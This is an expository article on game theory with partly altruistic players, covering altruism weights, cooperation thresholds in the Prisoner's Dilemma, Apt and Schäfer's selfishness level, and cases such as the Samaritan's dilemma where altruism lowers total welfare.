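# Games Between Partly Altruistic Players, and What Happens When They Misperceive the Payoffs

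## Games in which players care about themselves and about everyone

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on the choices of others as well as on her own. In most textbook models, each player tries only to get as much as possible for herself. Economists, and more recently computer scientists, have also studied players who care partly about what they get and partly about what everyone gets. For example, a driver might take a slower road to spare others a traffic jam. To act on their concern for others, these players need to know what is good for other people, and they may be wrong. Selfish players mostly avoid this problem.

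### The basic terms

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player from every combination of actions. Player i's private payoff, written u_i, is what she gets for herself, before counting any concern for others. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) calls this the material payoff.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

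| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, each player's payoff is called R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector's payoff is T (temptation) and the cooperator's is S (sucker's payoff). Here R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0.

A best reply is an action that does at least as well for a player as any other, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defecting is Row's best reply in both cases, and likewise Column's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only her own. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

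An equilibrium is pure if every player picks a single action and mixed if at least one player randomises. Randomising adds no equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, which is larger for every q. Other games have only mixed equilibria. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. No pure equilibrium exists, because whatever they show, one player would have done better by showing the other side. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player shows heads half the time.

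We judge outcomes for the group by social welfare, W, which is the sum of the private payoffs. An outcome with the highest possible W is a social optimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player cooperates, so W is 2. It would be 5 if one cooperated and 6 if both did.

Two ratios express such losses. The price of anarchy is W at the social optimum divided by W at the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The two are equal when a game has only one equilibrium, and here both are 6/2 = 3. They differ in the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they meet, the person who prefers that event gets 2 and the other gets 1; if they miss each other, both get 0. Meeting at either event is a pure equilibrium with W = 3, the maximum, so the price of stability is 1. The game also has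 a mixed equilibrium, in which each person goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and W averages 4/3. The price of anarchy is therefore 9/4 if mixed equilibria count and 1 if they don't, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret without knowing which equilibria its author allowed. In games about costs, such as travel times, the ratio is equilibrium cost divided by the lowest possible cost, so a larger number is still worse.

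Adding a constant to every payoff can change both ratios, as Apt and Schäfer (2011) point out in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. If every player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 10 extra units in every cell, incentives stay the same, but the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 26/22, about 1.2. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves both ratios unchanged. Alger and Weibull analyze a dilemma with payoffs 6, 2, 10 and 0, which are double those in the game above, and their conclusions also hold for that game.

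### Three ways to write a mixed aim

A player's utility is the quantity she tries to make large when she chooses. For a selfish player it equals her private payoff. For a partly altruistic one, three formulas are common:

- (1 − α)u_i + αW, a blend of her own payoff and social welfare. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, use this one.
- u_i + sW, her own payoff with a multiple of social welfare on top, as in Apt and Schäfer.
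- u_i + α(W − u_i), her own payoff plus α times the sum of the others' payoffs, as in Alger and Weibull.

The blend, (1 − α)u_i + αW, expands to u_i − αu_i + αW, which equals the last formula, u_i + α(W − u_i). Here α is the weight a player puts on every other player's private payoff when her own has weight 1. She is selfish when α = 0, and when α = 1 she counts everyone equally, including herself, so her utility is W.

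The formula with s needs one more step, because W already contains the player's own payoff and so counts it a second time. Separating her payoff from the rest gives (1 + s)u_i + s(W − u_i). Now divide by 1 + s. Dividing a player's whole utility by a positive number never changes which of two outcomes she prefers, so it leaves her best replies alone, and what remains is

u_i + [s/(1 + s)](W − u_i).

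Hence α = s/(1 + s), or equivalently s = α/(1 − α), where s is the welfare multiple and α is the altruism weight. A welfare multiple of 1 corresponds to an altruism weight of 0.5, and a multiple of 9 corresponds to a weight of 0.9. No finite s gives full altruism (α = 1).

We can check the formulas on the dilemma's payoffs with α = 1/2, which makes s = 1. Row's utility from mutual cooperation is 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 by the blend, 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 by the last formula, and 3 + 6 = 9 by the formula with s. If Row cooperates alone, the values are 2.5, 2.5 and 5. In both cases the formula with s gives twice the value of the other two, as expected, since 1 + s = 2.

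Apt and Schäfer prove the equivalence for two further versions from the computer science literature. Chen and Kempe, in work from 2008, used (1 − β)u_i + (β/n)W, where n is the number of players, and Caragiannis and co-authors, in 2010, used (1 − δ)u_i + δ(W − u_i). The conversions matter because a bare number tells a reader almost nothing about how altruistic a player is. In a game with ten players, a weight of one half can mean any of the following:

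| Utility | Altruism weight α it corresponds to | α if the weight is 1/2 and n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − α)u_i + αW | α | 1/2 |
| u_i + α(W − u_i) | α | 1/2 |
| u_i + sW | s/(1 + s) | 1/3 |
| (1 − β)u_i + (β/n)W | β/(n − (n − 1)β) | 1/11 |
| (1 − δ)u_i + δ(W − u_i) | δ/(1 − δ) | 1 |

To make things worse, authors reuse letters. Apt and Schäfer write α for what is here s, and γ for what is here α.

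Social welfare, W, is still the sum of private payoffs when the players are altruists, because adding up their utilities would count some people's payoffs more than once. If all players share one α, total utility is (1 − α + αn)W, which ranks outcomes exactly as W does. With unequal weights, the two measures can rank outcomes differently. If Row is fully altruistic and Column is selfish, their utilities sum to u_Row + 2u_Column, which is 9 when both cooperate and 10 when Row cooperates and Column defects. Total utility is therefore highest when Column exploits Row, even though W falls from 6 to 5 when Column defects. Chen and colleagues likewise measure performance by the original costs.

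### What the formula takes for granted

Defining W as a sum assumes that one player's payoff can be added to another's. The analysis of selfish players doesn't need this assumption. If we multiply all of Column's payoffs by ten, as if measuring them in a smaller currency, two selfish players still defect. But W is now 33 when both cooperate and 50 when Row cooperates and Column defects, so the social optimum has moved, and any Row who cares about Column faces a different decision. The choice of units, which doesn't affect what selfish players do, now determines how much Column's gains count relative to Row's.

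The weight also stays the same whether the other player is richer or poorer, and whether she has just done Row a favour or cheated her. In the simplest version, each player gives everyone else the same weight, although different players may have different weights. A negative α would describe spite, and an α above 1 would describe a person who puts others before herself. Chen and colleagues exclude both cases.

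A player with this utility also does not care how payoffs are spread among the others. With three players, she is indifferent between the other two getting 5 each and one of them getting 10 while the other gets nothing. Intentions do not affect her utility either, because only payoffs enter the sum. She values the others' private payoffs, not their utilities, so she takes no extra satisfaction in a neighbour's pleasure at a third person's luck. Chen and colleagues note that economists have studied utilities that depend on one another in this way, and that under suitable technical conditions they reduce to the simple form.

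### Where the weighted sum comes from

The idea goes back to Edgeworth (1881), who in *Mathematical Psychics* considered two people bargaining, one with utility P and the other with utility Π, and supposed that the first might try to maximise P + λΠ. He called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. He argued that as both people's coefficients grow, the range of bargains they might settle on narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. An appendix describes a person for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", rather than for nothing or "for one", and Edgeworth expected the fraction to shrink with social distance. The usual modern version is simpler, with a single weight for everybody. Edgeworth also stated openly what adding different people's utilities assumes, taking it as an axiom that pleasures are measurable and that one being's can be equated with another's.

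The modern form grew out of public goods experiments, in which each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it out equally. Each person earns most by keeping everything, but many contribute anyway. Ledyard's 1995 survey of such experiments, *Public Goods*, suggested as one explanation that people maximise their own payoff plus a multiple of the group's total. Chen and colleagues call this perhaps the first published suggestion of a model like theirs. One testable consequence is that altruists should give more in a larger group if each contributor's own return stays the same, because each contribution then benefits more people.

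Later work tested altruism more directly and found the weighted sum too simple to describe people. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, review three decades of this work and conclude that a large majority of people have some concern for others' payoffs. Much of the evidence comes from games that strangers play once and anonymously, so hopes of a returned favour or a good reputation cannot explain the results. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a passive stranger, and on average gives away around 20 per cent. In the ultimatum game, the stranger may refuse the division, leaving both with nothing. Many refuse lopsided offers. Proposers often foresee this, and on average they offer about 40 per cent.

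No single non-negative weight produces both patterns. Suppose a proposer offers 2 out of 10. Accepting is worth 2 + 8α to the responder and refusing is worth 0, so she would refuse only if α were below −1/4, while a dictator who gives money away must value the stranger's payoff positively. If private payoffs are simply amounts of money, a dictator with α below 1 should keep everything, because each unit she gives away costs her 1 and is worth only α to her. A modeller can explain the giving by assuming that extra money matters less to a person the more of it she has, but the refusals need a different theory. Under inequity aversion, the weight on another's payoff depends on who is ahead, and is typically positive towards those who have less and negative towards those who have more. Under reciprocity, it depends on how kind a player believes the other has been to her.

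So the experiments are good evidence that people care about one another's payoffs, but poor evidence that α is constant. The weighted sum is still used because it is easy to calculate with and because one number covers the range from selfishness to full concern for the total. It does not accurately describe a person who refuses an insulting offer, but it suits questions about how a given degree of altruism would affect a group, and it suits designed agents whose makers can write down the utility.

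### What a player wants and what she believes

The analysis so far concerns what players want and assumes that they know the payoffs. Without that assumption, we need to distinguish the objective game from the perceived game. The objective game has the private payoffs that players actually receive. The perceived game is the one a player believes she is in, and two players in the same objective game may perceive different games.

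Suppose Row is entirely selfish and faces the dilemma above, but believes that a lone defector gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because she expects a fine that does not exist. If she thinks Column will cooperate, her best reply is to cooperate too, since she expects 3 from cooperating and only 2 from defecting. A Row who knew the true payoffs and cared enough about Column would also cooperate, so an onlooker who sees only the choice cannot tell the mistaken egoist from the informed altruist. Telling both of them the true payoffs would distinguish them, because the egoist would switch to defecting and the altruist would keep cooperating.

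Players' beliefs affect what they receive only by changing what they do. If the mistaken Row cooperates and Column defects, Row gets 0 and Column gets 5, whatever Row believed.

Chen and colleagues use "perceived cost" for a player's cost after including her concern for others, which can be confusing because the players in their model don't misperceive anything. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, likewise separates the material payoff an agent receives from the utility by which she chooses. One of his cases is the Kantian player, who rates each action by what she would get if everybody took it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Her rule for choosing is unusual, but she can still know the payoffs accurately and know that Column is about to defect.

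False beliefs can affect altruistic players in more ways than selfish ones. A selfish Row needs Column's payoffs only to predict what Column will do, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma she doesn't need to predict that, since defecting is best for her whatever Column does. Once α is above zero, Column's payoffs are part of Row's own utility, so an error about them can change which action Row thinks is best even if she predicts Column's action perfectly. Row can also have every private payoff right and still misjudge how much Column cares about her, which is a mistake about what Column wants.

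Edgeworth partly anticipated this problem. He conceded that a person experiences her own pleasures directly, while other people's are "only inferred", but replied that taking more measurements could make up for their lower quality, as it does with a poor instrument. Averaging over more people does reduce random errors, but it won't correct the bias of an altruist who always overestimates how much others enjoy what she enjoys.

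## How a weight on others changes a game's equilibria

Suppose both players know the payoffs and each other's altruism weights. A positive α can change which action each player prefers, and so which outcomes are equilibria, even though the available actions and the payoffs from each outcome stay the same. For games with two players and two actions, simple algebra gives the exact weights at which this happens.

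### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Start with Row's choice when Column cooperates. If Row cooperates too, both get R, and her utility is R + αR. If she defects, she gets T and leaves Column with S, so her utility is T + αS. Cooperating is at least as good when

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The numerator is what Row would gain by defecting, and the denominator is what Column would lose. If Column defects instead, Row's utility is S + αT from cooperating and P + αP from defecting. Cooperating is then at least as good when

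α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Here the numerator is what cooperating costs Row, and the denominator is what it gives Column.

With R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector. If both players have a weight below 1/4, defecting is best whatever the other does, and they still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 2/3, cooperating is best whatever the other does. Between the two values, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. At α = 1/2 the utilities are:

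| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, with two pure equilibria. In each, one player cooperates, the other defects, and W is 5. If Column defects, a half-altruistic Row cooperates, because doing so lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises Column's by 4, which counts for 2. If Column cooperates, she defects, because she gains 2 and Column's loss of 3 counts for only 1.5.

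Other payoffs give a different middle range. Take R = 1, P = 0, T = 2 and S = −2, so that a lone cooperator suffers a serious loss. The threshold is now 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. At α = 1/2 the utilities are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now each player wants to do the same as the other. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one can catch a hare alone. Its pure equilibria are mutual cooperation, with W = 2, and mutual defection, with W = 0.

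The middle range is Chicken if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector (T − R > P − S), and a stag hunt if she gains less. If the gains are equal, the thresholds coincide and there is no middle range. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, uses a dilemma of this kind, with R = 3, P = 2, T = 4 and S = 1. Both thresholds are 1/2, so the players switch directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as α rises.

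Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, derive the same thresholds in another notation. Their players put a weight of δ on the other's payoff and 1 − δ on their own, so the thresholds become (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S). For the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, these are 2/5 and 1/5, which convert to α = 2/3 and α = 1/4. The paper sorts players into four types: unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who ignore what the other does, conditional cooperators, who match it, and conditional defectors, who do the opposite.

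These types also help predict play when the players have different weights. In the dilemma that turns into Chicken, a Row with a weight of 1/2 is a conditional defector. She cooperates and gets 0 against an egoist, who always defects, but she defects and gets 5 against a Column with a weight of 0.8, who always cooperates. In the dilemma that turns into a stag hunt, a Row with the same weight is a conditional cooperator. She defects against an egoist, so W is the same as it would be with two egoists.

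### Odds that depend on the other player's weight

Chicken and the stag hunt each have a mixed equilibrium as well. A player randomises only if her two actions give her the same utility, and whether they do depends on how often the other player cooperates. Suppose Column cooperates with probability q in the dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0. Switching from defecting to cooperating changes Row's utility by 3α_Row − 2 if Column cooperates and by 4α_Row − 1 if Column defects. Row is indifferent when

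q(3α_Row − 2) + (1 − q)(4α_Row − 1) = 0,

which gives q = (4α_Row − 1)/(1 + α_Row).

Each player's probability of cooperating depends only on the other player's weight. When both weights are 1/2, each player cooperates with probability 2/3, and W averages about 5.1. But if Row's weight is 0.6 and Column's is 0.3, Column cooperates with probability 0.875 and Row, the more altruistic player, with probability of only about 0.15. This happens because Row's concern for Column makes her reluctant to defect, so defecting tempts her enough to leave her indifferent only if Column cooperates very often.

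This equilibrium is a poor prediction of what altruists would do, because small departures from it grow. If Column cooperates slightly more often than q, Row's best reply is to always defect, and Column's best reply to that is to always cooperate, which puts them at a pure equilibrium.

In the stag hunt the same calculation gives q = (2 − 2α_Row)/(1 + α_Row). Row is willing to cooperate only if she thinks the probability that Column will cooperate is at least q. This threshold is 2/3 when her weight is 1/2, and 2/9 when it is 0.8.

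### Dilemmas between altruists

Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, argues that altruists can face the Prisoner's Dilemma too, in reply to the objection that it has little to do with real life because real people care about one another. The thresholds imply that for any weight below 1, some payoffs produce a dilemma for players with that weight. For example, if R = 1, P = 0, T = 11 and S = −10, both thresholds are 10/11, so two players with a weight of 0.9 still defect. Their utility is 1.9 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −0.1.

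At α = 1 no dilemma is possible, because both players' utilities equal W and they therefore rank the outcomes identically. In a dilemma, each player's favourite outcome is the other's least favourite. Tilley calls this remedy "very tenuous" and gives an example in which slightly more altruism creates a dilemma. Two people get $20 each if both cooperate and $19 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $40 and the defector gets nothing. Egoists would both cooperate and get $20, because cooperating earns each of them more whatever the other does. If each person instead puts a weight of 0.45 on their own money and 0.55 on the other's, α is about 1.2. Mutual cooperation is then worth 20 to each of them and mutual defection 19, but a lone defector has a utility of 22 and a lone cooperator only 18. Each defects so that the other can have the $40, and both end up with $19.

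Equal weights don't guarantee a good result either. In another of Tilley's games, both players get $9 if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the cooperator gets $10 and the defector gets nothing. Two egoists both cooperate, since that is best for each whatever the other does. Two people who weigh each other's payoffs equally with their own want only to match, but neither can know which action the other will pick.

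Almeida gives a version in which the extra equilibrium is also worse. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3.5 and mutual defection gives each 3, while a lone cooperator gets 5 and a lone defector 0. Egoists again cooperate. But if Row expects Column to defect, cooperating would give her 2 more and Column 3 less, so she prefers to defect once her weight on Column's payoff exceeds 2/3. If both players' weights are above 2/3, mutual defection is an equilibrium, which it was not for egoists.

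Almeida also adds a third player, Side, an egoist who always defects. Row and Column then get 3 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one of them cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Two egoists would defect and get 4 each. If Row and Column weigh each other's payoffs equally with their own and ignore Side's, they can get stuck cooperating at 3 each, because neither wants to switch alone. Almeida concludes that impartial concern has no general advantage, and that the result depends on which dilemmas people meet. These invented games refute the claim that more concern for others always makes cooperation easier, but they can't show how common such cases are.

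### The selfishness level

In larger games, a single number is useful for measuring how much altruism the best outcome requires. Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest s for which some social optimum is a pure Nash equilibrium when every player's utility is u_i + sW, where u_i is the player's own payoff and W is social welfare.

The calculation of the selfishness level starts from a social optimum and considers every change by a single player that would raise her private payoff. If such a change raises her payoff by g and lowers W by ℓ, a player with utility u_i + sW will not make it when sℓ ≥ g, that is, when s is at least g/ℓ. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of the change. The smallest s that makes the optimum an equilibrium is the largest appeal factor over all players and all such changes. If the game has several optima, the selfishness level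 is the smallest such s among them.

The same condition is simpler in terms of the altruism weight. If a player gains g and W falls by ℓ, the others must together have lost g + ℓ. Substituting s = g/ℓ into α = s/(1 + s) gives

α = g/(g + ℓ),

which is her private gain divided by the loss to everyone else. The dilemma's threshold against a cooperator, (T − R)/(R − S), has exactly this form. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and W falls from 6 to 5. So s = 2 and α = 2/3.

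In one public goods game, four players have equal budgets and the organiser doubles the common pot. Each unit contributed becomes two, and each player receives half a unit. A player who holds back a unit therefore gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and W falls by 2 − 1 = 1. The selfishness level is s = 1/2, so α = 1/3. A direct calculation gives the same α, because the other three players lose half a unit each, or 1.5 in all, and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The gain and the loss are the same whatever the others contribute, so when the weight on others is above 1/3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute the whole budget.

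Apt and Schäfer's general formula for this game is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1), where n is the number of players and c is the factor by which the pot grows, with c < n. The effect of group size depends on whether c changes too. With ten players and a pot that still doubles, each contributor gets back only a fifth of a unit, and the altruism weight needed rises from 1/3 to 4/9. If the pot instead grows fivefold, so that each contributor still gets back half a unit, the weight needed falls to 1/9. This agrees with the earlier prediction that altruists should give more in larger groups if their own return stays the same.

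Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the selfishness level unchanged, because the constant cancels out of both the gain and the loss. By contrast, adding 10 to every payoff lowered the dilemma's price of anarchy from 3 to about 1.2. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number also leaves the selfishness level unchanged, because it scales the gain and the loss equally. The multiplier must be the same for all players. Doubling only Column's payoffs shifts the social optimum to the outcome in which Row cooperates and Column defects, and the selfishness level drops from 2 to 1/7.

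Apt and Schäfer also prove that a finite game has a selfishness level of 0 exactly when its price of stability is 1, but that the two measures can otherwise vary independently. For example, raising the dilemma's payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 halves the price of stability from 3 to 1.5. The selfishness level stays at 2, because the payoff for mutual defection doesn't affect whether a single player gains by leaving mutual cooperation.

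They left open what would happen with other definitions of social welfare. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, try one that penalises inequality. They replace the sum of payoffs with the sum of their logarithms, and a player's own payoff with its logarithm. The weight needed to sustain mutual cooperation becomes (log T − log R)/(log R − log S), provided all payoffs are positive. Unlike the ordinary threshold, this one changes when every payoff rises by a constant. If we add 1 to each payoff in the dilemma, it is about 0.29, and if we add 10, it is about 0.55, while the ordinary threshold stays at 2/3. When payoffs are small, an exploited cooperator loses a large share of what she had, and logarithms make that loss count for more.

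### Where altruism short of full concern is not enough

Apt and Schäfer calculate the selfishness level of several standard games. The table also gives the corresponding altruism weights.

| Game | Selfishness level s | Altruism weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with n players; cooperating costs c and gives b to each other player | c/(b(n − 1) − c) | c/(b(n − 1)) |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by c < n | (1 − c/n)/(c − 1) | (n − c)/(c(n − 1)) |
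| Traveler's Dilemma with bonus b | (b − 1)/2 | (b − 1)/(b + 1) |
| Cost sharing, one facility per player | at most c_max/(2c_min) − 1, or 0 if that is negative | at most 1 − 2c_min/c_max, or 0 if that is negative |
| Tragedy of the Commons, Cournot and Bertrand competition | infinite | none below 1 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100 as compensation. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus b for the traveller who made it and minus a penalty b for the other. Selfish travellers undercut each other down to 2. At the optimum both claim 100, and the most tempting deviation is to claim 99, which gains the deviator b − 1 and lowers W by 2. A weight of 1/3 is enough to prevent this when b is 2, but the travellers need a weight of about 0.96 when b is 50.

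In the cost-sharing game, each player uses one facility, and the users of each facility split its cost equally. Suppose one player has to use a facility costing 10, and another can either share it or use her own for 2. If she switches from sharing to her own facility, her cost falls from 5 to 2, but the total rises from 10 to 12. This gives s = 3/2 and α = 3/5, which match the bound in the table. The bound depends on how far apart the highest and lowest facility costs (c_max and c_min) are, but not on the number of players.

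A game with finitely many outcomes has an infinite selfishness level only if, at every social optimum, some player can gain by moving to another social optimum. Such a move leaves W unchanged, so caring about W doesn't deter the player from making it. In Matching Pennies, for example, W is zero everywhere, so all four outcomes are optimal, and in each of them one player can gain by switching. If mixed equilibria count, the game's selfishness level falls to 0, because W is also zero when both players randomise. Finite congestion games, where players choose among roads or other facilities that get slower with use, always have a finite selfishness level. These games have a potential, a single quantity that rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits her. At the social optimum with the highest potential, no player can gain by moving to another optimum, since that would raise the potential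 further.

The Tragedy of the Commons has an infinite level for a different reason. Each player takes a share x_i of a common resource and receives x_i(1 − t), where t is the total taken, or nothing if t exceeds 1. Then W = t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2. Suppose two players take 1/4 each. If one of them takes a small extra amount ε, she gains ε/4 − ε² and W falls by ε².

| Extra amount taken | Private gain | Fall in W | s needed | α needed |
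|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.000249 | 0.000001 | 249 | 0.996 |

The smaller a player's step away from the optimum, the more altruism it takes to prevent it. Because W is smooth and flat at its maximum, a small step lowers it only in proportion to the square of the step. The player's own payoff is not at its peak there, so it rises roughly in proportion to the step. As the step shrinks, the ratio of the player's gain to the loss in W grows without limit, so no finite s is large enough to prevent every such step. The same reasoning applies to many games in which players choose an amount from a continuous range and the total payoff is highest strictly inside that range.

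The same algebra applies to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as output rises. Only the firms are players, so W is their combined profit, and an altruistic firm in this model helps keep prices high at the customers' expense, even at the "social optimum". In Bertrand competition, the firms choose prices and the cheaper one gets all the customers. If both charge the price that is best for them jointly, either can undercut the other by a tiny amount and gain almost half of the total profit, while the total hardly changes. Because the private gain jumps, the argument about slopes isn't needed here.

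In the commons, players can get very close to the optimum even though the game's selfishness level is infinite, meaning, as Apt and Schäfer comment, that no amount of sharing in social welfare will lead them to choose an optimum. Except in equilibria where the players use up the whole resource, two players with weight α each take 1/(3 + α). Selfish players thus reach 89 per cent of the highest possible W, players with a weight of 1/2 reach 98 per cent, and players with a weight of 0.9 reach 99.9 per cent.

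### Bad equilibria that remain

At the selfishness level, a good equilibrium becomes possible, but the players may still end up in a bad one. The dilemma that turns into a stag hunt has a selfishness level of only 1/2, which corresponds to α = 1/3. Yet mutual defection is an equilibrium at every weight up to and including 1, because neither player can raise W by cooperating alone. In the commons, it is also an equilibrium at every weight for two players to each take the entire resource, because neither can save any of it by taking less.

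The Traveler's Dilemma is a more extreme case. Selfish travellers have one equilibrium, in which both claim 2. Suppose instead that the bonus is 2 and the weight is 1/2, which is above the required 1/3. If both claim 50, a traveller who lowers her claim by one gains 1 but costs the other 3, and one who raises her claim loses 2 while the other gains 2. With a weight of 1/2, she does neither. The same calculation works for any matching pair of claims, so there are now 99 pure equilibria, with W ranging from 4 to 200. Altruism lowers the price of stability from 50 to 1 but leaves the price of anarchy at 50.

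Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure, the smallest s at which every equilibrium is optimal, but found it "not very promising" because it is often infinite. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can improve either player's payoff by switching alone, however much they care about each other, so the stricter measure is infinite even though the game's ordinary selfishness level is 0.

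*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses another strict test, under which a dilemma is resolved only if each player's part in a welfare-maximising outcome is best for her whatever the others do. For the two dilemmas above, this requires a weight at least as high as the larger of the two thresholds. The dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 is the harder one by the selfishness level, needing a weight of 2/3 rather than 1/3, but the easier one by this stricter test, because 2/3 is still enough while the other dilemma needs full altruism. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends a measure of this kind to multi-step games and estimates it using trained agents.

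The selfishness level is the more useful measure when something besides altruism, such as a conversation beforehand or an established custom, can lead players to the good equilibrium. Without such guidance, a weight just above that level may achieve very little in a stag hunt.

The selfishness level also doesn't measure improvements that stop short of the optimum. In the dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, the best pure equilibrium has W = 2 when α is below 1/4, W = 5 between 1/4 and 2/3, and W = 6 above that. Most of the benefit therefore arrives at 1/4, well below the selfishness level of 2/3. Apt and Schäfer suggest addressing this by calculating the price of stability at every value of s, rather than finding only the point where it reaches 1. In this dilemma, the price of stability for pure equilibria falls from 3 to 1.2 and then to 1.

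## When more altruism lowers total welfare

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, W at the best pure equilibrium never falls as the players' altruism weight rises from 0 to 1. In some other games, altruism makes the group worse off, even though every player knows the payoffs and the other players' weights. This can happen when altruists face a coordination problem that egoists don't, meet people who exploit their generosity, are too kind to punish, or are too few in a mostly selfish group.

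### New coordination problems, and weights that stop halfway

*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts 2006) argues that concern for others can create a coordination problem that egoists would not have. It also argues that, even without a coordination problem, total welfare W can be lower than among egoists if people care somewhat about others but more about themselves.

Almeida's game, in which egoists cooperate but altruists can get stuck at mutual defection, is an example of the coordination problem, and simple algebra shows when it arises. Suppose cooperating is best for an egoist whatever the other player does, so that R > T and S > P, and suppose also that R > P. If both players are defecting, a player who switches to cooperating gains S − P, and the other's payoff changes from P to T. If T is below P, she prefers not to switch when

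α ≥ (S − P)/(P − T).

This threshold is 1 or less only if 2P ≥ S + T, meaning W is at least as high when both players defect as when only one does. An altruist then has a reason not to be the first to leave mutual defection, although both players would gain if they left together. Egoists do leave, because they ignore the loss their switch causes the other player. The threshold formula gives 2/3 in Almeida's game.

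Full altruism always leaves a good equilibrium available. Every player's utility is then W, so nobody can gain by leaving a social optimum. Partial altruists have no such guarantee. For example, suppose Row decides whether to help Column, while Column decides whether to be careful:

| | Column is careful | Column is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Row doesn't help** | 8, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **Row helps** | 7, 6 | 1, 9 |

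Helping costs Row 1 and gives Column 3 if Column is careful. If Column is careless, it costs Row 3 and gives Column 9. In both cases Row helps when her weight is above 1/3. Once Row helps, carelessness gains Column 3 and costs Row 6, so Column is careless unless her own weight is above 1/2. If both players have the same weight, the game has a single equilibrium on each side of these thresholds:

| Shared weight α | Equilibrium | W |
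|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | No help, careful | 11 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Help, careless | 10 |
| Above 1/2 | Help, careful | 13 |

In the middle range, Row cares enough to help, but Column doesn't care enough to be careful. Row is right to help, because if she stopped helping a careless Column, W would fall from 10 to 4.

### Exploited generosity

Economists call a closely related problem the Samaritan's dilemma. *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan 2025, a reprint of a 1975 essay) distinguishes an active and a passive form. In the active form, the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. In the passive form, she prefers to help only if the recipient has made no effort to help himself. In both forms, a recipient who foresees the help has less reason to make an effort.

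Suppose a child first decides whether to save or spend. If he spends, his parent may then pay 2 to give him something worth 3, such as rent he could have covered himself if he had saved.

| | Parent | Child | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child saves | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Child spends, parent doesn't help | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Child spends, parent helps | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A parent with a weight of 0.8 helps once the child has spent, because her utility is 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 if she helps and 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8 if she doesn't. A selfish child foresees this and spends, because he ends up with 4 instead of 3. His spending lowers W from 8 to 7 and the parent's utility from 7.4 to 6.2.

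The parent would do better if she could commit in advance to refusing. But refusing a child who has already spent lowers her utility by 3α − 2, which is 0.4 at α = 0.8 and 1 at α = 1, so her threat to refuse becomes less believable as she becomes more altruistic. A parent with α below 2/3 would refuse, and her child would save.

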